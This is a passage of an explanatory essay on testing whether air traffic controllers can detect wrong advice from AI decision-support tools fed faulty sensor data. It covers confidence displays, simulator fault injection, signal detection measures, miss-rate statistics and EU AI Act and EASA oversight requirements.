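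These results don't contradict McGuirl and Sarter's. The instructor pilots had relevant expertise and could see from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response was working. The participants in the 2026 study were not medical professionals and had much less to compare the figures with. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept answers with poor uncertainty estimates, because language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but a confidence display is unlikely to help if its figures don't match the system's accuracy.

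### Confidence that assumes sound data

A faulty sensor can easily make software's displayed confidence a poor guide to its accuracy. Software that has received a false position for B may calculate the closest point of approach without indicating any uncertainty. If developers measured its accuracy on sound data, the display will still show that figure when the data are bad.

Let $s$ be the probability that advice is right when the data are sound, $b$ the probability that it is right when they are faulty, and $f$ the share of inputs that are faulty. The overall probability that the advice is right is

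$$P(\text{right})=(1-f)\,s+f\,b.$$

In the earlier example, $s$ was 98% and $b$ was 30%. If 5% of inputs are faulty, the advice is right about 95% of the time. If 40% are faulty, as might happen near a source of interference, it is right about 71% of the time. The display shows 98% in both cases. A controller who believes this figure will expect two wrong pieces of advice in every 100, but near the interference there will be about 29, and 28 of those will come from faulty data.

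The automatic comparison of ADS-B with radar described earlier would be more useful than lowering the displayed figure to 71%, which would be more accurate but wouldn't help the controller decide which advice to reject. The next table shows the results if the comparison flags 90% of faulty positions and mistakenly flags 5% of sound ones.

| Share of inputs that are faulty | All advice that is right | Unflagged advice that is right | Flagged advice that is right |
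|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| 40% | 71% | 94% | 35% |

Even with 40% of inputs faulty, the controller could keep using the unflagged advice much as before and would know to work out the rest by hand. But a common-cause fault would raise no flag, and the advice would keep its 98% figure.

The skin-lesion display was a step in this direction because it separated confidence in the conclusion from the quality of the input. In one type of case that Ventura and colleagues describe, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11. The reliability score measured how closely the AI's processing of an image matched its processing of similar training images. A check like that can catch strange data but not plausible errors. Software would probably give a high score to a false position that put an aircraft 8 miles further back on a normal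 route, because it would look like ordinary traffic.

The display should therefore show what its confidence figure depends on. For the advice to turn A north, it could read "98% if B's position is correct", followed by "radar disagrees by 8 miles". The controller would then know which sensor to doubt, and could see when the disagreement ended.

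## Testing whether operators can judge the advice

An operator may follow bad advice even when the display names the doubtful sensor. To find out whether this happens, an organisation has to give working operators some bad advice in a simulator and record what they do. How much it learns depends on how the test team makes the advice bad.

### Building the faults

The team should choose faults that resemble those in incident records, including some that are hard to see. The Delft researchers used a lag of 7.5 miles partly because people could see it on the diagram, which suited a comparison of two displays. A readiness test that used only that fault would not show how controllers cope with a lag of 3 miles, which can still hide a loss of separation. Interference also often affects a whole area, so some runs should give several aircraft false positions at once.

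Experimenters should put the fault into the sensor data and let the tool produce its own advice from it. Scripting the advice, as the Delft researchers did, is useful for comparing groups, but it leaves out the fault's other effects. A false position for aircraft B might also set off a needless conflict alert, suppress a real one, or make the tool change its advice with every update. Any of these could warn the controller that something is wrong, or distract them.

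Advice based on faulty data can still be safe. For example, the tool may have B in the wrong place but still send A safely behind it. Before any controller takes part, the team should therefore run each scenario, apply the advice to the true positions and calculate how close the aircraft come. If they stay more than 5 miles apart, the advice is valid and rejecting it is a mistake, even though a sensor is faulty.

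The example of aircraft A and B gives a good pair of scenarios. In both, the tool's data put B 48 miles west of A, and the tool advises A to turn north. B really is 48 miles west in one scenario and the turn is valid, but in the other B is 40 miles west and the aircraft collide. The advice and its timing are identical, so a difference in how controllers respond probably comes from the fault. The Delft researchers did not match their runs in this way, but they did rotate the sector by 180 degrees to stop people from recognising traffic they had already seen.

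The team also has to decide how far the fault spreads.

| Where the fault is | What could reveal it | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The radar symbols on the screen | Whether controllers compare the advice with the display |
| Display only | A mismatch, although the advice is valid | Whether they work out which source is wrong, or blame the tool every time |
| Both | Only something off the screen, such as the pilot's distance from a ground beacon | Whether procedures or automatic checks catch a fault that the display can't show |
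| Neither | – | How often controllers reject valid advice |

The test should include the third row even though nearly every controller will accept the advice. They can hardly be blamed for that, but whoever approves the system needs to see it happen. If nothing off the screen reveals the fault, the organisation can't count the controller as a safeguard against it.

### The people and their workload

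The participants should be working controllers or pilots, using the same controls and procedures as on duty. At Delft, many people pressed "accept" just to take charge of an aircraft, which they wouldn't have to do with normal controls.

A controller's normal workload includes radio calls, coordination with other sectors and the usual amount of traffic, as well as difficult moments such as shift changes. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, examined 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by remote operators cluster around handovers and emergencies. A test for controllers could therefore introduce one fault just after a shift change, when the new controller has not yet built a picture of the traffic.

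### Four separate measurements

The team should record detection, diagnosis, the decision to accept or reject the advice, and the outcome (how close the aircraft actually came), because none of these measurements can replace another. The table gives four invented results from the same wrong advisory.

| Noticed the mismatch | Blamed the right source | Decision | Closest true distance | Likely explanation |
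|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Rejected | 9 miles | Preferred a different route and was lucky |
| Yes | Yes | Accepted, then replaced | 8 miles | Pressed "accept" to clear the message |
| Yes | No | Accepted, then adjusted | 2 miles | Thought the advice was only inefficient |
| Yes | Yes | Rejected | 3 miles | Understood the fault but chose a poor alternative |

The team would pass the first and fourth controllers if it recorded only button presses, or the first and second if it recorded only the distance between aircraft. Only the second and fourth understood the fault, and the fourth still lost separation.

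Benk and Sokol warn that focusing on outcomes can hide how people reach their decisions, and that people are strongly inclined to judge a decision by its result. This applies to separation too, even though it has a clear right answer. The first controller's 9 miles is a good result, but it is no reason to expect the controller to get a good result again.

Detection and diagnosis are harder to measure than the other two because they happen in the controller's head. Thinking aloud, as at Delft, is awkward for a controller who is also talking to pilots. It is probably better to stop the simulation straight after the decision and ask what the controller saw, as in one of the life-support experiments. This works only once per person, because being asked prompts them to look for more faults, so the team could save it for each controller's last run.

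The team should also set the scoring rules before the first session. Otherwise, if it wants the system to pass, it could decide afterwards that the second controller's "accept" was really a rejection. Zhang and colleagues recommend preregistered analyses, which researchers commit to before they see the data.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Many studies of automation use questionnaires, which are much cheaper than simulator tests. But questionnaires measure attitudes, and people may follow a tool they say they distrust. They may also measure attitudes too imprecisely to reveal a large difference in reliability.

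*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 qualified US Army drone operators in the Army's simulator. During a 60-minute mission, an automated aid reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90% accurate with 10% false alarms for half of the operators, and 70% accurate with 30% false alarms for the rest.

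Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82). The researchers had expected a difference of about one standard deviation and found less than 0.2. The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the better aid agreed more that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But if enough questions are tested, a few will show a difference by chance, and these tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to reach significance.

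The study doesn't prove that the questionnaires are useless. The pandemic cut recruitment from a planned 34 people to 22, and with 11 in each group, a difference as large as the researchers expected would have reached statistical significance only about 60% of the time. The operators also may not have noticed how accurate their aid was. That should worry a test team just as much, because a questionnaire can't reveal a danger that the operators haven't noticed.

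The researchers also recorded how operators used the aid, but their report analyses only the questionnaires. An analysis of whether operators confirmed false reports would have been far more useful for a decision about readiness.

One result relevant to workload is that the most tired operators showed the largest difference in trust between the good aid and the poor one. Most of the operators had been on duty for over 12 hours. Wilson and colleagues cite other experiments in which tired people became more sensitive to an aid's failures. Their own result is weak evidence because so few people were divided into three levels of fatigue, but it is a reason to test controllers at the start and end of a shift rather than assume that tired ones will accept more advice.

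### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose a group of controllers rejects 18 of 24 wrong advisories and 4 of 32 valid ones. The 75% rejection rate for wrong advisories could, on its own, come from skill or from a habit of rejecting advice. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing that rate with the 12.5% rejection rate for valid advisories.

Imagine that every advisory causes some amount of doubt, which varies from one advisory to the next and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Valid advice causes an average doubt of 0, and wrong advice causes an average doubt of $d'$. The controller rejects the advice whenever doubt exceeds a threshold $k$. If $H$ is the share of wrong advice that the group rejects and $F$ is the share of valid advice that it rejects, then

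$$H=\Phi(d'-k),\qquad F=\Phi(-k),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $z$ be its inverse, which turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. Rearranging gives the sensitivity $d'$ and the bias $c$, which is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two curves:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=k-\frac{d'}{2}=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

Here $H$ is 0.75 and $F$ is 0.125, so $z(H)$ is 0.67 and $z(F)$ is −1.15. The sensitivity is 0.67 + 1.15, or about 1.8. The bias is half of 1.15 − 0.67, or about 0.24. A sensitivity of 0 would mean the group couldn't tell wrong advice from valid advice. A positive bias means the group leans towards accepting advice.

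The next table adds two more invented groups.

| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Valid advice rejected | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 24 (75%) | 4 of 32 (13%) | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| Suspicious | 22 of 24 (92%) | 12 of 32 (38%) | 1.7 | −0.53 |
| Rejects everything | 24 of 24 (100%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | About 0 | −2.1 |

(The formulas break down at 100%, so the last row uses a common correction that adds half a rejection to each count and one advisory to each total.)

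If the team counted only rejections of wrong advice, the last group would rank first with a perfect score, which its members could have got without looking at the screen. The suspicious group would also score higher than the original one because it needs less doubt before it rejects advice, even though it is no better at telling good advice from bad.

The suspicious group might still be safer. If one advisory in 1,000 is wrong in service, then out of 100,000 advisories the original group would catch 75 of the 100 wrong ones and reject about 12,500 correct ones. The suspicious group would catch about 92 and reject about 37,500 correct ones. For each additional wrong advisory it caught, it would reject about 1,500 more correct ones. That may be acceptable if the catch prevents a collision and the controllers have time for the extra work, though they probably don't have time in a busy sector.

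By the same formulas, the Delft participants had a sensitivity of about 0.7 and a bias of about 0.9, though some of that bias came from people who pressed "accept" to gain control. The team should look at individual results as well as pooled figures like these, because a controller who accepts everything can go unnoticed in a pooled figure.

It should also report the uncertainty, which is large in a test this small. Even if all 56 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the original group's sensitivity would run from about 1.0 to 2.6.

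### Faults that people meet once a year

In the Delft study, 6 of each participant's 16 advisories were wrong, and the researchers had warned everyone that position errors could occur. A controller who encounters such a fault once a year has much less reason to look for one, so the results may not apply to such a controller.

The bias would probably change first. If the original group kept its sensitivity of 1.8 but its bias rose from 0.24 to 1.5 after months of good advice, it would reject only 28% of wrong advice, down from 75%, and fewer than 1% of valid advisories. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would think the tool had improved. The group's sensitivity might also fall if people stopped looking at the radar before they accepted advice.

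The first fault each person meets is the best guide to what will happen in service. In one of the life-support experiments, most students who had not practised with missed faults overlooked the first one, but few overlooked the second. Averaging the two results would have hidden this difference. A test team should report first encounters separately and include long stretches of valid advice before and after them.

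This makes the test expensive, because each controller can supply only one first encounter. A small test proves less than it seems to. Suppose that controllers face 24 wrong advisories and reject them all. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{24}$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

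$$(1-p)^{24}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/24}\approx 0.12.$$

A group that would miss about one fault in eight could therefore get a perfect score one time in 20.

| Independent trials | Upper limit on the miss rate with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 24 | 12% | 18% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

The trials are seldom independent. If eight controllers face three faults each, and anyone who catches the first always catches the other two, the 24 trials contain only eight independent results. The upper limit is then 31%.

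Few organisations can bring 299 controllers into a simulator for one study, but many already bring their controllers in for refresher training. If a service with 300 controllers put one unannounced fault into each person's annual session, after a year it would have 300 first encounters with a fault. Colleagues would talk, so later participants might expect a fault. Varying the fault and its timing would help, as would including a fault in only some of the sessions in the first year.

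Whoever approves the system then has to use the miss rate to estimate how many dangerous advisories controllers will follow. If the tool is likely to give 20 dangerous advisories a year, a miss rate of 12% means that controllers will follow two or three of them. The same miss rate would be much easier to accept if an automatic comparison with radar had already withheld 18 of the 20, leaving only two to reach controllers. The test result alone isn't enough to decide whether the system is ready, because it doesn't show how often the sensors fail.

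### What European regulators require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in service by the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public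 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It excludes systems meant only to assist users or improve efficiency. A tool that warns of a failing pump would probably qualify, while one that only saves fuel would not. However, an efficiency tool can also give dangerous advice if a failed sensor gives it bad data, so the distinction seems reasonable only while the sensors work.

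The Act's requirements reach aviation through aviation law. The 2026 regulation amends seven articles of that law so that future rules on AI safety components must take those requirements "into account". It sets no deadline for these rules, but it requires the equivalent rules for machinery to apply by 2 August 2028.

EASA is drafting the aviation rules, and its terms of reference cover air traffic services and controller licensing. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still listed the specifications as a proposal.

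Until there are rules, developers can use EASA's concept paper on machine learning. Its second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them, and has chapters on managing errors and failures. But EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds advanced automation and more AI techniques.

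Article 14 does not require a test in which operators receive advice based on faulty sensor data. Other articles of the Act require resilience to faults and testing against measures defined in advance, but they don't require such a test either. EASA's concept paper can't oblige anyone to run one, and its proposed specifications were not binding in September.

An authority could still ask for such a test. EASA suggests that authorities ask developers whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. A false position is an abnormal condition, and a developer probably could not answer the second question without watching controllers deal with one.

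The same paper suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that wants to name the controller as that person should first have to show that controllers reject wrong advice and have a source of data that the tool doesn't use.
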